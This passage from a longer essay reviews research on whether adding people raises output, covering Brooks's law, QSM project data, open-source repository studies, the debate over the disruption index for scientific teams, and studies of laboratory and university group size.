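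Meyer and Brooks are closer on trading people for time than Meyer suggests. Both deny that a manager can double a project's speed by doubling its staff. Meyer gives the example of a job that takes three developers a year, which no manager could finish in a month by hiring 36.

### Large and small teams in QSM's database

The most detailed figures on real commercial projects come from Quantitative Software Management (QSM), a company that sells tools and services for estimating software projects. QSM analysed its own database, and it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should plan their staffing with good historical data.

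QSM's *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression* compares software projects completed after 1994 that had roughly five people or fewer at their peak with those that had roughly twenty or more. For an information system of 100,000 lines of code, the typical small team had 4 people and the typical large team had 32. The large team finished about a week earlier but used 178 person-months, compared with 24.5 for the small team. At QSM's rate of $12,000 per person-month, the difference is about $1.84 million.

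Four people need at least six months to put in 24.5 person-months, so the week that the large teams saved was less than 4% of the schedule. They spent more than seven times as much and created over five times as many defects. QSM suggested that correcting these defects used up most of the time the large teams had gained. The pattern was more extreme in engineering systems and real-time embedded systems.

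In a second analysis, QSM's *Technology Can Only Do So Much*, Kate Armel examined large information technology projects that had exceptionally many people for their size. Those with up to 100,000 lines of code took an average time or less. Larger ones lost this advantage, though most still finished in a normal amount of time. Defect rates were worse than average, and the differences in both defects and cost grew with project size. The table's cost figures use a rate of $10,000 per person-month.

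| Lines of code | Average staffing | Exceptionally high staffing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $2.0 million | $5.6 million | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | $3.0 million | $10.5 million | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | $4.4 million | $20.2 million | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | $7.8 million | $47.3 million | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000 | $11.7 million | $87.9 million | 7.5 |

Armel said it was "hard to tell" whether the data supported Brooks's law. Heavily staffed projects had much lower output per person, but they did not consistently finish later. The data also don't show when people joined, so a project that had 32 people from its first month counts the same as one that reached 32 near the end.

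As with the productivity figures in Brooks's book, managers may have assigned more people to harder projects, which lines of code do not reveal, or added staff to projects that were already late. In either case, the heavily staffed projects would have taken longer than average with a normal team, so the extra people saved more time than the figures suggest. Conversely, if large teams write more code to do the same thing, comparing projects with the same amount of code makes large teams look better than they are. The data give good reason to expect large teams to be expensive, but do not provide a reliable estimate of how much time they save.

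### How long newcomers take to become useful

McConnell and Brooks disagreed mainly about training. In Brooks's example, newcomers to a two-month-old project need a month of training, which McConnell called absurd. He thought training took much less of the existing staff's time than it would have to for Brooks's law to hold, but neither man had measurements.

The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014), a post on a software blog, treats training as an investment, which the project recovers from the newcomer's later work. A simple version of the calculation needs four quantities. Suppose a newcomer takes *t* months to train, uses up a share *m* of one experienced person's time during training, produces a share *a* of normal output meanwhile, and a share *q* afterwards. If *m* is larger than *a*, the project loses (*m* − *a*)*t* person-months during training. It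 breaks even if the newcomer joins at least

*t* + (*m* − *a*)*t*/*q* months

before the end.

A newcomer who spends two months in training, producing nothing and taking up half of a colleague's time, and then works at full speed must join at least three months before the project ends to make up for the lost work. If the newcomer works at half speed during training, their output offsets the colleague's lost time and the project loses nothing. The length of the training therefore matters less than how much the newcomer produces during it compared with the teaching time. Someone who takes six months to reach full speed need not delay the team if their output at least matches the teaching time throughout. The calculation leaves out communication and the work of dividing the job again, and it assumes that the newcomer has something useful to do.

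Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, found that onboarding consists mostly of engineering tasks such as fixing bugs and adding small features. Newcomers do some real work while they learn, so *a* is probably above zero, although a small bug fix can take more of a colleague's time than it saves. Ju and colleagues also note that developers often move between teams, so existing employees may have to go through onboarding again.

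In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon observed eight recent graduates for a total of 85 hours, all within their first six months as developers at Microsoft. A related paper, *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again* (Begel and Simon, 2008), describes following new Microsoft developers over two months as they wrote and debugged code, designed software and dealt with their teams. Both studies were qualitative. Nobody timed how long the eight graduates took to ramp up, and eight people would be too few to establish a typical time.

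Begel and Simon traced many of the newcomers' problems to poor communication skills and social naivety. In a chapter of *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010), they report that many new hires at Microsoft had a mentor for their first few months, and they recommend the most intensive mentoring in the first month. This suggests that newcomers take up most of their team's time at the beginning, at least where managers follow the advice. It also fits Gren's argument that a newcomer has to learn how a group works as well as what its code does.

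New graduates are a poor guide to the people a sensible manager would send to a late project. An experienced developer from another team in the same company may already know the tools and some of the people. The six months in the simulation by Caulfield and colleagues do not fill this gap, because they were an assumption about a hypothetical project. A manager would need weekly records of the output of newcomers with different backgrounds and the time their colleagues spent on them.

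### Testing the effect on the finish date

Abdel-Hamid considered repeating the same project under identical conditions, changing only the initial estimates. He concluded that this was possible in theory but infeasible in practice, and used his model instead. Diana Baker (1992) studied how managers make decisions by using a simulated project, which is much cheaper than letting them experiment on real software. The effect of hiring in such a study still depends on what the simulation's programmer assumed about it.

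A large company with more late projects than spare developers could run a trial by choosing by lot which projects got help. The projects would not need to be identical, because with enough of them in each group, differences in difficulty and management would tend to balance out. The company would have to record the features delivered and the defects as well as the finish date for both groups, because a project can finish on time by dropping features. Before the draw, it would also have to record how much work each team thought was left and which tasks had to wait for others, because the simulations predict that extra staff help most when a lot of work remains and people can divide it. QSM's comparisons cannot test that prediction, because managers chose which projects got large teams.

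## Open-source projects and output per developer

Anyone may read and change the code of open-source software, and many contributors are volunteers. A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores every accepted change, or commit, with its author and date. These records show when each person started and stopped committing code, whereas QSM's figures on commercial projects did not include joining dates. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, makes millions of these histories public.

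Two groups of researchers at ETH Zurich used such histories to study how a team's output changes with its size. One found that output per developer rises as the team grows, and the other found that it falls.

### Opposite results from similar data

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and counted the people who committed code in each window and the commits they made. Output grew in proportion to

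*c*^β,

where *c* is the number of active developers. The typical β was about 4/3, so twice as many active developers made about 2.5 times as many commits, or 26% more each. Individual projects ranged from about 1 to 3.

In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer studied 58 popular projects, each worked on by at least 50 developers, with over 580,000 commits by more than 30,000 people in total. In all 58, output per team member fell as the team grew. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect, after the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard as the group gets larger.

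The two groups measured team size and output differently. Sornette and colleagues counted everyone who committed code in the five-day window as part of the team. Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had committed in the last 295 days, because a developer who had been inactive for that long had less than a 10% chance of committing again. They measured output over seven days by the number of characters that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the old code into the new. Sornette and colleagues reported that they had measured output in commits, but Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, found that they had counted the files changed in each commit, and one of Sornette's group confirmed this by email.

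### Who counts as a member of the team

These choices can reverse the result. The table compares two weeks, two years apart, in an invented project.

| | Early week | Later week |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed in the last 295 days | 10 | 40 |
| People who committed this week | 2 | 4 |
| Commits this week | 4 | 12 |
| Characters changed this week | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Commits per active developer | 2 | 3 |
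| Commits per member of the 295-day team | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Characters per active developer | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Characters per member of the 295-day team | 400 | 150 |

Commits per active developer rise by half, but commits per member of the 295-day team fall by a quarter. Characters per active developer also fall by a quarter, because the larger team makes smaller commits. Scholtes and colleagues thought smaller commits in larger teams were common in real projects. Total commits and total characters both rise, so the table gives no evidence that the project would have got more done with fewer people.

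The definition of the team also made a large difference in the real data. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2019) lists the exponents that Scholtes and colleagues obtained. For the 295-day team, characters changed per person active that week scaled with team size to the power −0.36, and characters changed per team member to the power −0.86. Doubling the team therefore lowered output per active developer by 22% and output per team member by 45%.

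Together, these exponents imply that the number of people active in a given week grew only as about the square root of team size. More than half of the fall in output per team member therefore came from members who committed nothing that week. Some of them may have been coordinating with others, but some had probably lost interest or left.

The five-day definition, by contrast, leaves out a developer who commits nothing because they spent the week answering colleagues' questions. The lost time therefore doesn't lower measured output per person, although it is exactly the communication overhead that Brooks described. The 295-day definition includes this developer, but also a volunteer who left in the spring.

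Even in the steepest of these results, total output grows with team size. If output per member scales as team size to the power −0.86, total output scales as team size to the power 0.14, which is an increase of about 10% each time the team doubles.

### Maillart and Sornette's reply

Maillart and Sornette argued that the two results mostly concern different projects. Of their 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, and Scholtes and colleagues had excluded projects of that size. Maillart and Sornette accepted that output grows faster than proportionally only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time. Beyond that, they found that output was roughly proportional to the number of active developers. This claim is much narrower than the original paper's title suggests, and it does not rule out diminishing returns in large projects.

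They also objected to the use of averages, because a few people do most of the work in open-source projects and one person's burst of activity can change the average a great deal. But their own method has the same problem. As Gut and Goldman point out, output per person is total output divided by the number of people, so it makes no practical difference which of the two a researcher compares with team size.

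Another objection was that the 295-day definition left out one-time contributors, who Maillart and Sornette said had made 40% of the commits. Their share can be at most about 5%, because each made only one commit and the data contains 581,000 commits by about 31,000 people. The 40% is presumably their share of the contributors. Scholtes and colleagues repeated their analysis without one-time contributors and still found that output per member fell.

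Maillart and Sornette made a stronger argument when they questioned whether counting characters is better than counting commits. A developer who fixes a security flaw by changing one character may have done more for the project than someone who rewrote a whole file.

### Exceptional contributors

Sornette and colleagues proposed two explanations for the rise in output. The first is that developers prompt each other to work. For example, one developer commits a new function, another finds a bug in it, and a third uses it to build something else. If so, developers really become more productive when their colleagues are active.

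The other explanation does not require any cooperation. Suppose the share of developers who contribute more than *x* commits is *x*^(−μ). In a group of *n* people, the most productive one will typically contribute the amount that only one person in *n* exceeds. Setting *n* × *x*^(−μ) equal to 1 gives

*x* = *n*^(1/μ).

If μ is below 1, the most productive people account for a large part of the total no matter how big the group is, so the total also grows as *n*^(1/μ). If μ is 3/4, the exponent is 4/3, which is what Sornette and colleagues observed.

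Under this explanation, larger groups have a higher average because they are more likely to include an exceptional developer. A manager who already has one gains nothing by adding ordinary colleagues. The formula also cannot hold for arbitrarily large groups, because one person can write only so much code in five days.

Sornette and colleagues combined both explanations in one model, in which each commit can set off further commits. The typical exponents in their data were close to the model's predictions, but the data gave only limited support for the predicted link between the growth of output and the distribution of work among developers. They acknowledged that they had studied successful projects, which are more likely than others to show this kind of activity.

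*Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (Murić et al., 2019) extended the question from a few hundred groups to millions. According to Gut and Goldman, the study found that output grew faster than team size in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the effect was weaker in teams of more than ten. It also measured a team's effective size, which depends on how evenly members share the work. Ten people who contribute equally have an effective size of ten, but if one person does 91% of the work and the other nine do 1% each, it is about 1.6. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive, which fits Brooks's case for the surgical team.

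### Co-editing networks

Scholtes and colleagues suspected that coordination caused the fall in output per developer. They used the code to estimate who needed to coordinate with whom, because repositories do not record most conversations. They built co-editing networks, in which a link joins two developers when one changes code that the other wrote. If Ben rewrites a line that Ana wrote, he has to understand what she did and may have to ask her.

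As teams grew, the number of links grew faster than the number of people, so the average developer had to build on the work of more colleagues. Output per person fell most steeply in the projects where the number of colleagues per developer rose fastest. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes this as evidence that growing coordination overhead is one cause of the Ringelmann effect in software teams. In its own analysis, developers were significantly less productive when they edited other people's code than when they edited their own.

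This is some of the best evidence that communication overhead matters in real teams, but it is indirect. A link shows that one person changed another's code, but not whether the two talked or for how long. Ben may have understood Ana's line at once, while two other developers may have argued for a week over a design without ever editing each other's files. Reading unfamiliar code is also closer to ramp-up than to communication, and a developer working alone would need some of the same time to get back into code written years earlier.

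Changes in who contributes could also lower average output per developer. Suppose five developers each produce 100 units of work a month, and the project becomes popular enough to attract 45 visitors who produce one unit each. Average output drops from 100 to 10.9 units, even though the original five produce as much as before and total output rises by 9%. The visitors may also edit code written by many different people, which adds links to the network.

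Motivation is harder to detect. Psychologists after Ringelmann found that people often make less effort when nobody can tell who did what. In open-source projects each commit carries its author's name, which should reduce this effect, but a volunteer may still leave a dull bug for somebody else. Maillart and Sornette noted that free-riding is difficult even to define when nobody has to contribute.

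### A sample with teams of every size

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights*, tried to settle the dispute with a better sample. Three of them, including Schweitzer, had also worked on the 2016 study. Of about 162,000 active GitHub projects that met their criteria, 59% had two to four developers, so a random sample would contain few large teams. They therefore divided the projects into ten groups by team size and sampled from each. The resulting 201 projects had teams of 2 to 1,711 people, with more than 100,000 developers and over 3 million commits in total.

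They also merged the accounts of developers who used several names, and dropped the largest and smallest 2.5% of commits to exclude imported code. They measured team size and eight kinds of output over the same 42 weeks, which gave 1,188 observations. Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures. The table shows four of them, with percentages calculated from the published coefficients.

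| Measure of output | Coefficient of team size | Output per person if the team doubles | Total output if the team doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | −0.20 | −13% | +74% |
| Characters changed | −0.33 | −20% | +59% |
| Lines of code | −0.31 | −19% | +61% |
| Functions | −0.29 | −18% | +64% |

Team size explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in output per person. The most productive small teams produced thousands of times as much per person as the least productive small teams. The coefficients for all eight measures would correspond to a returns exponent λ between 0.66 and 0.80 if team size alone determined output.

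Gote and colleagues then added two measures from the co-editing network: the average number of colleagues whose code a developer edited, and the share of edits made to other people's code. Together with team size, these explained between a third and a half of the variation. The team-size coefficients became more negative, ranging from −0.36 to −0.52, so doubling the team would lower output per person by 22% to 30%.

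The steeper figures come from comparing teams of different sizes whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues. In practice, that number tends to rise as a team grows, at least up to about 50 people. The smaller coefficients in the table include this change in how people work together, so they are more relevant to deciding whether to enlarge a team.

The network results also complicate the coordination explanation. As expected, teams produced less when a larger share of their edits was to other people's code. But developers who edited the code of more colleagues were more productive, perhaps because making more changes brings a developer into contact with more people's code. Gote and colleagues concluded that the structure of collaboration can explain the fall in output per developer. However, the coefficient of team size grew when they accounted for this structure, whereas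 it should have shrunk towards zero if the structure explained the whole fall.

The number of colleagues whose code a developer edits levels off in teams of more than about 50 people, and the share of possible links that exist falls as teams grow. Large projects therefore have far fewer than the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links that would exist if everybody worked on everybody else's code. This supports Brooks's view that organisation can limit the communication a project needs, though these figures don't measure how much time each link takes.

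For two of the eight measures, a curve with a peak fitted better than a steady decline. Output per person was highest at 7 people on one measure and 19 on the other. Gote and colleagues warned against treating either number as an ideal team size. The curves were nearly flat around their peaks, and the peaks disappeared when the researchers included the network measures.

One proposed explanation for earlier findings of rising output per person is that small projects dominated the samples. Among small teams, the larger ones tend to collaborate more, and more collaboration is associated with higher output. A researcher who overlooks collaboration could attribute its benefit to team size.

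### Swapping the methods

Gut and Goldman tested how much of the disagreement came from the choice of projects. They recovered the histories of 159 of the 164 projects that Sornette and colleagues had studied, and all 58 that Scholtes and colleagues had studied. They reproduced both original results, then applied each method to the other group's projects.

Output per person fell in 130 of the 159 projects from the earlier study under the method of Scholtes and colleagues, but rose in 55 of the 58 large projects under the method of Sornette and colleagues. The result therefore depended much more on the method than on the size of the projects, which undermines the explanation both sides had favoured.

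Each method also had a flaw that biased its result in the expected direction. Sornette and colleagues calculated a slope for each 250-day period and averaged the slopes for each project. Gut and Goldman could reproduce the original figures only by leaving out every period whose slope was not clearly different from zero (using a threshold of *p* < 0.01). A slope of zero means that total output did not change with the number of active developers, so this filter removed many of the periods in which extra people made little difference. Without it, the average exponent was about 15% lower, and the number of projects in which output grew more slowly than the team rose from 4 to 30 out of 206.

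The method of Scholtes and colleagues was sensitive to data from a project's early days. A small team may write code privately for months and then upload it all when it opens a public repository. Two or three people then appear to have produced months of work in a week, so any later, larger team looks unproductive by comparison. When Gut and Goldman left out each project's first 330 days, the number of projects with rising output per person increased from 29 to 76.

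The results still differed after both corrections. Output per person rose in about 85% of all the projects under Sornette and colleagues' corrected method, and in about 37% under Scholtes and colleagues' corrected method. Gut and Goldman did not test whether the rest of the gap came from the different time windows used to count team members, but the figures for active developers and 295-day teams suggest that much of it did.

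The studies also made different comparisons, neither of which isolates the effect of adding people. Sornette and colleagues compared five-day windows within the same 250 days, so they mostly measured what happens in busy weeks. Before a release, more developers are active and each does more, so output rises faster than their number even if they don't help each other. Scholtes and colleagues compared periods across a project's whole history, as it gradually grew larger and older.

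### Four tools for reading the same histories

Researchers use software to extract commits, authors and links from repositories, and the choice of tool can affect the result. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, used four such tools to repeat three published studies, including that of Gote and colleagues. They kept each study's statistical analysis the same for all four tools, so any differences in the results came from the extracted data.

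The broad conclusions of two of the three studies held with every tool, but the third study's conclusion changed depending on the tool used. The tools often disagreed even on basic counts. GrimoireLab includes commits from all branches of a project (the parallel versions people work on), while the other three tools read only one branch. For the database system PostgreSQL, GrimoireLab showed activity peaking in the most recent period, while the others showed an overall decline.

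Hoess and colleagues found that the tools largely agreed on who the developers were but differed much more on the links between them, because each tool defines collaboration differently. For one period of the Flink project, the four networks differed in the number of people and in the number and strength of their links. Estimates of team size are therefore probably more reliable than estimates of how many colleagues each person works with, and the evidence that coordination causes the fall in output per developer is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself.

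### Relevance to late projects

None of these studies tests Brooks's law, because a repository records how much code people changed but not when they had planned to finish. Most open-source projects have no final deadline, and nobody assigns extra developers to them because they are late. The best-designed study, by Gote and colleagues, supports the claim that output per person tends to be lower in larger teams. It also suggests that larger teams produce more in total. QSM's commercial data show a similar pattern, although QSM's large teams saved far less time than their size would suggest.

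It is also unclear how much team size itself contributes to the difference. Projects that are already doing well attract developers, which makes large teams look more productive than they are. Older projects tend to have more developers and more users who would notice a mistake, so their developers may make smaller, more careful changes, which would make large teams look less productive. Gote and colleagues included only projects still active in 2020, so their data leave out teams that grew and then disbanded.

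Changed code is also a poor measure of progress. Gote and colleagues counted simplifications as output, which is reasonable because shorter code is often better. But if one developer adds a function and another removes it a month later, both changes count as output. Two people who write competing versions of a feature may also both appear productive if the project accepts one version and later replaces it with the other. Because the measure can include duplicated work, total output may grow more slowly with team size than the coefficients imply.

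## Scientific teams and laboratories

Bibliographic databases record who wrote each scientific paper and which later papers cited it. Researchers have used them to study whether larger groups do better science. Some studies examine teams, while others examine laboratories or whole fields. A team is the set of people who wrote one paper. A laboratory is a standing group with a leader, whose members write many papers in different combinations. A field is everyone who works on a subject, most of whom never meet.

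Adding a person has different drawbacks for a team, a laboratory and a field. In a team, one more author has to agree on the paper, and a laboratory has to train its new member. A newcomer to a field may take up nobody else's time but spend two years on a result that someone else is about to publish.

Findings also depend on whether studies examine whole institutions or research teams. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews studies of whether research output grows faster or slower than the resources used. Of 13 studies of whole universities or institutes, nine found that output grows faster and three found that it grows more slowly. Of 12 studies of research teams, three found faster growth, three found slower growth, three found proportional growth, and two found that medium-sized teams did best.

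### Small teams and the disruption index

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), the best-known study of teams, Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams extend existing ones.

Their measure was the disruption index. For a given paper, let *F* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index is

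*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

Suppose a paper has one reference. Of ten later papers, five cite only the paper, two cite both, and three cite only the reference. Then *D* is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. *D* would be −1 if all ten had cited both, and 1 if all ten had cited only the paper, because it would have replaced its predecessor in the literature.

A paper with a low score can still be important. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, compares two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model called self-organised criticality, and most later papers that cited it did not cite its references. The other reported an experiment that won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize, the creation of a Bose-Einstein condensate, which is a state of matter that physicists had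 already predicted. Later papers almost always cited it together with its predecessors, so its score was low.

In the 2017 version, which used more than 50 million works, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their own work took longer to attract citations.

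Some of the difference in originality between small and large teams comes from the kind of work people do in large teams. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and accounted for topic, nearly two-thirds of the difference remained, so it isn't simply that original people prefer to work alone. But the same person may work alone on a speculative idea and recruit nine colleagues for a large, predictable experiment, in which case adding nine people to the speculative project might not have changed its originality.

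### The dispute over reference lists

Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued that citation inflation had distorted the finding that larger teams are less disruptive. Disruption scores fell as the number of citations grew, and teams got larger over the same period, so team size and disruption would be negatively correlated even if neither affected the other. When they controlled for this, larger teams were slightly more disruptive. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) credits them with improving the understanding of citations but describes the debate as unsettled.

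In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that their critics had counted citations for only five years after publication. Lin and her co-authors used the same statistical model on about 1.9 million papers and also found that team size had a positive effect on the disruption index over five years, but the effect was negative over 10, 20 and 25 years. They got nearly the same pattern when they compared short and long citation windows for a single set of 676,831 papers. Their explanation is that the work of small teams often goes unnoticed for a decade or more, so a short window misses much of its influence.

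Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, returned to the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more papers, and the index tends to fall as a list gets longer, whatever the paper contributed. Suppose the invented paper above also cited a popular methods handbook. One of the five later papers in *F* also cites the handbook, so it moves to *B*. Thirteen unrelated papers cite the handbook, so they join *R*. The index drops from 0.3 to (4 − 3)/23, or about 0.04, although the paper's contribution is the same.

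Using about 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their reference lists were about as long as those of single-author papers, then recalculated the disruption index. Disruption fell with team size before the deletions but rose with it afterwards. This was true for every citation window they tried, from two years to no limit, so the short window cannot explain their result.

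However, the deletions may correct too much. A single author with ten references chose all ten. If a team cited forty papers and ten are kept at random, those ten may leave out most of the work the team built on. Later papers then appear not to cite the team's predecessors, which raises its score. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain as well as how many. They present the exercise as a check on the index and do not claim that it isolates a cause.

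They also proposed a new measure, which calculates the index separately for each reference and averages the results. In the invented example, the score against the original reference is still 0.3. Six later papers cite the paper but not the handbook, one cites both and thirteen cite only the handbook, so the score against the handbook is 0.25. The average is 0.275, so adding the handbook makes little difference. On this measure, average disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

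Huang and Xie tested both measures on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes. They calculated how often each measure ranked a recognised paper above an ordinary one, which guessing would do half the time. The new measure did so 94% to 98% of the time. The standard index did so 73% of the time for the Nobel papers but only 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year.

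This seems to favour the new measure, but the measure may give papers higher scores partly because they are cited often. Suppose 10% of the papers that cite a work also cite one of its references, and 200 other papers cite only that reference. A work with 1,000 citations then scores (900 − 100)/1,200, or 0.67, while a work with ten citations scores (9 − 1)/210, or 0.04. In both cases, 90% of the papers citing the work did not cite the reference. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both tend to have many citations. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references alone could not explain their results, but the number of citations is the more obvious alternative explanation.

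Both sides have adjusted for the length of reference lists, but over long time windows they still disagree about whether small teams are more or less disruptive than large ones. The claim that small teams are more disruptive is therefore much less secure than its fame suggests, and the opposite claim is no better established. The index also does not measure how long the work took or how many hours went into it, so resolving the disagreement would not show whether extra authors speed up research.

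### Benefits and organisational costs by discipline

Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, tried to separate the benefits of a larger team from the costs of organising it. They fitted a curve to each of 19 disciplines, using 14 million papers from 1960 to 2020. For a team of *g* authors, the payoff is

*R*(*g*) = α*g*^β e^(−γ(*g* − 1)).

The parameter α sets the scale, β determines how fast the benefits grow with team size, and γ determines how fast organisational costs grow. If β is larger than γ, the payoff is highest at a team size of *g* = β/γ. For geology, the estimates were 2.54 for β and 0.58 for γ, which puts the best team size between four and five. In philosophy, β was about zero, so people did best working alone.

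The calculation behind these curves uses neither the time people spent coordinating nor the amount they produced, so the curves don't measure coordination cost directly. Zheng and Hou assumed that scientists choose team sizes that suit them, and that common sizes must therefore have high payoffs. Their formulas make the payoff proportional to the number of papers with *g* authors multiplied by *g*². A discipline with 900 two-author papers and 400 three-author papers would have the same payoff for both sizes. If funders required larger consortia, or departments began to list their heads as authors, the apparent benefits of teamwork would rise.

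The fits also have problems. For physics, Zheng and Hou report a β of about zero, which implies that the payoff is highest for a single author, but also a higher payoff for four authors than for three. They conclude that the payoff, which they call "synergy", accounts for 75% to 85% of the link between team size and disruption in several disciplines. Within a discipline, though, they calculate the payoff from team size alone, so it adds no information about how a team works. The result may only mean that disruption does not change linearly with team size.

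The effect of newcomers is closer to Brooks's concern. In *Team formation and team performance*, Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues (2022) calculated what share of the working relationships in each team were new. A team of four is half "fresh", for example, if one member has never published with the other three, who have all published with each other, because three of the six pairs are then new. Across 43 million papers, small teams received the most citations at a moderate level of freshness, while citations for large teams kept rising with freshness.

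Perhaps too many new co-authors disrupt a small team, while a large team can absorb them. That would fit both the time newcomers need to ramp up and Gren's argument that a newcomer unsettles the whole group. But new co-authors also bring colleagues who may read and cite the paper, and citations do not measure how long the team took to finish. The study is better evidence about whom to include in a project than about adding people to a late one.

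### What one more person adds to a laboratory

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked the heads of British biology laboratories how many people worked for them, and looked up each head's publications over the previous five years. The 398 laboratories whose heads gave usable replies averaged 7.3 people, including the head, and 22 papers. The number of papers rose with laboratory size to the power 0.57, so laboratories twice as large published about 48% more papers.

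That looks like a loss from coordination, but Cook and colleagues found a simpler explanation. A straight line fitted the number of papers well:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (number of staff besides the head).

A model in which extra people contributed less and less did not fit significantly better. The table shows what the line implies.

| Staff besides the head | Papers in five years | Papers per person, including the head |
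|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 27.2 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 46.2 | 2.3 |

Papers per person fall steeply as a laboratory grows, even though the nineteenth member of staff adds as many papers as the first. The average falls because every laboratory has one head, who accounts for about ten papers, and each additional person spreads that contribution over more people. Meetings and poor communication are not needed to explain the decline, though a researcher who saw only the figures for papers per person might blame them.

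A postdoctoral researcher added about 3.5 papers to a laboratory's output in five years, and a PhD student added about 1.5. Where the papers appeared and how often they were cited depended very little on laboratory size.

The fitted line also implies that four laboratories of five people would produce about 71 papers, compared with 46 for one laboratory of twenty. Cook and colleagues therefore recommended funding more laboratory heads, each with a small group, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as a head. They warned that hiring more heads would probably lower the average quality of heads.

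The study has weaknesses that could hide a coordination cost. Most of the laboratories had fewer than ten people and the largest had 31, so it provides little evidence about very large ones. It compared the number of staff on a single day with the number of papers from five years, so a laboratory that had just expanded would look unproductive. The papers had 9.3 authors on average, many of them from other laboratories, so part of each laboratory head's ten papers may be the work of collaborators elsewhere.

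The stronger claim that total output eventually falls has less support. Jeremy Berg, a former institute director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reported that publications rose with a laboratory's funding up to about $750,000 a year and then declined. The NIH later required extra review of grants to well-funded laboratories. Cook and colleagues pointed out that Berg had given no statistical evidence for the peak, and thought his data might show only a weak link between funding and output.

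### Returns to size in Italian universities

Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2012), in *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity*, studied larger units. They divided Italian science into 183 fields and compared universities within each one, covering about 39,500 scientists at 77 universities. Each group was all of a university's research staff in one field, such as its organic chemists, who may work in several laboratories. They measured productivity as citations per staff member, adjusted for subject and year, with credit for each paper shared among its authors.

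In each field, they classed each university's group as small or large and as having high or low productivity, then tested whether size and productivity were related. In organic chemistry, for example, 15 of the 24 large groups had high productivity, compared with nine of the 24 small ones. They set aside 59 fields in which size was related to the share of outstanding or inactive researchers, because staff quality could explain any difference in productivity there. Of the remaining 124 fields, 18 had higher productivity per person in larger groups and 106 showed no clear relationship. None showed clearly lower productivity in larger groups.

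Abramo and colleagues described the 106 fields as having constant returns to size. That is reasonable, but their test would miss a modest effect because it only distinguished high from low values and no field had more than about 60 universities. In numerical analysis, 13 of the 23 large groups had high productivity, compared with 10 of the 24 small ones, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few universities. The 18 positive results also need some caution, because about 12 of the 124 fields would pass the threshold by chance, though those chance results would not all be positive.

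### The size at which quality levels off

Unlike Brooks, Ralph Kenna and Bertrand Berche treated contact between colleagues as a benefit. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010), the strength of a group of *N* people is

*aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2,

where *a* is a person's average contribution and *b* is what each pair adds by working together. This is the same count of pairs that Brooks used, but here each pair raises the group's output instead of using up its time. Quality, which they defined as strength per person, therefore rises as the group grows. Eventually people can't keep up with any more colleagues, the group splits into smaller ones, and quality rises more slowly or levels off.

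In the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, panels of experts graded the work that universities submitted. In applied mathematics, quality rose with group size up to about 13 people and much more slowly afterwards. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, put this breakpoint at 25 people for physics, 36 for chemistry and 41 for medical sciences. They found none in pure mathematics and concluded that it must be four or fewer. Computer science had three possible breakpoints, at 11, 33 and 49, perhaps because it contains several kinds of work.

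At such a breakpoint, quality per person stops rising quickly, but total strength continues to grow as people are added. People sometimes mistake the breakpoint for the largest size worth having. In an invented example, quality is 20 + 2*N* for groups of up to 12 people and stays at 44 for larger ones. An extra person then adds 42 units of strength to a group of five, 62 to a group of ten and 44 to a group of twenty. The newcomer is most useful in the group of ten, because everyone already there gains a colleague. Under the model, a new position adds more strength to a group below the breakpoint than to one above it, provided the smaller group has already reached about half the breakpoint, which Kenna and Berche call the critical mass.

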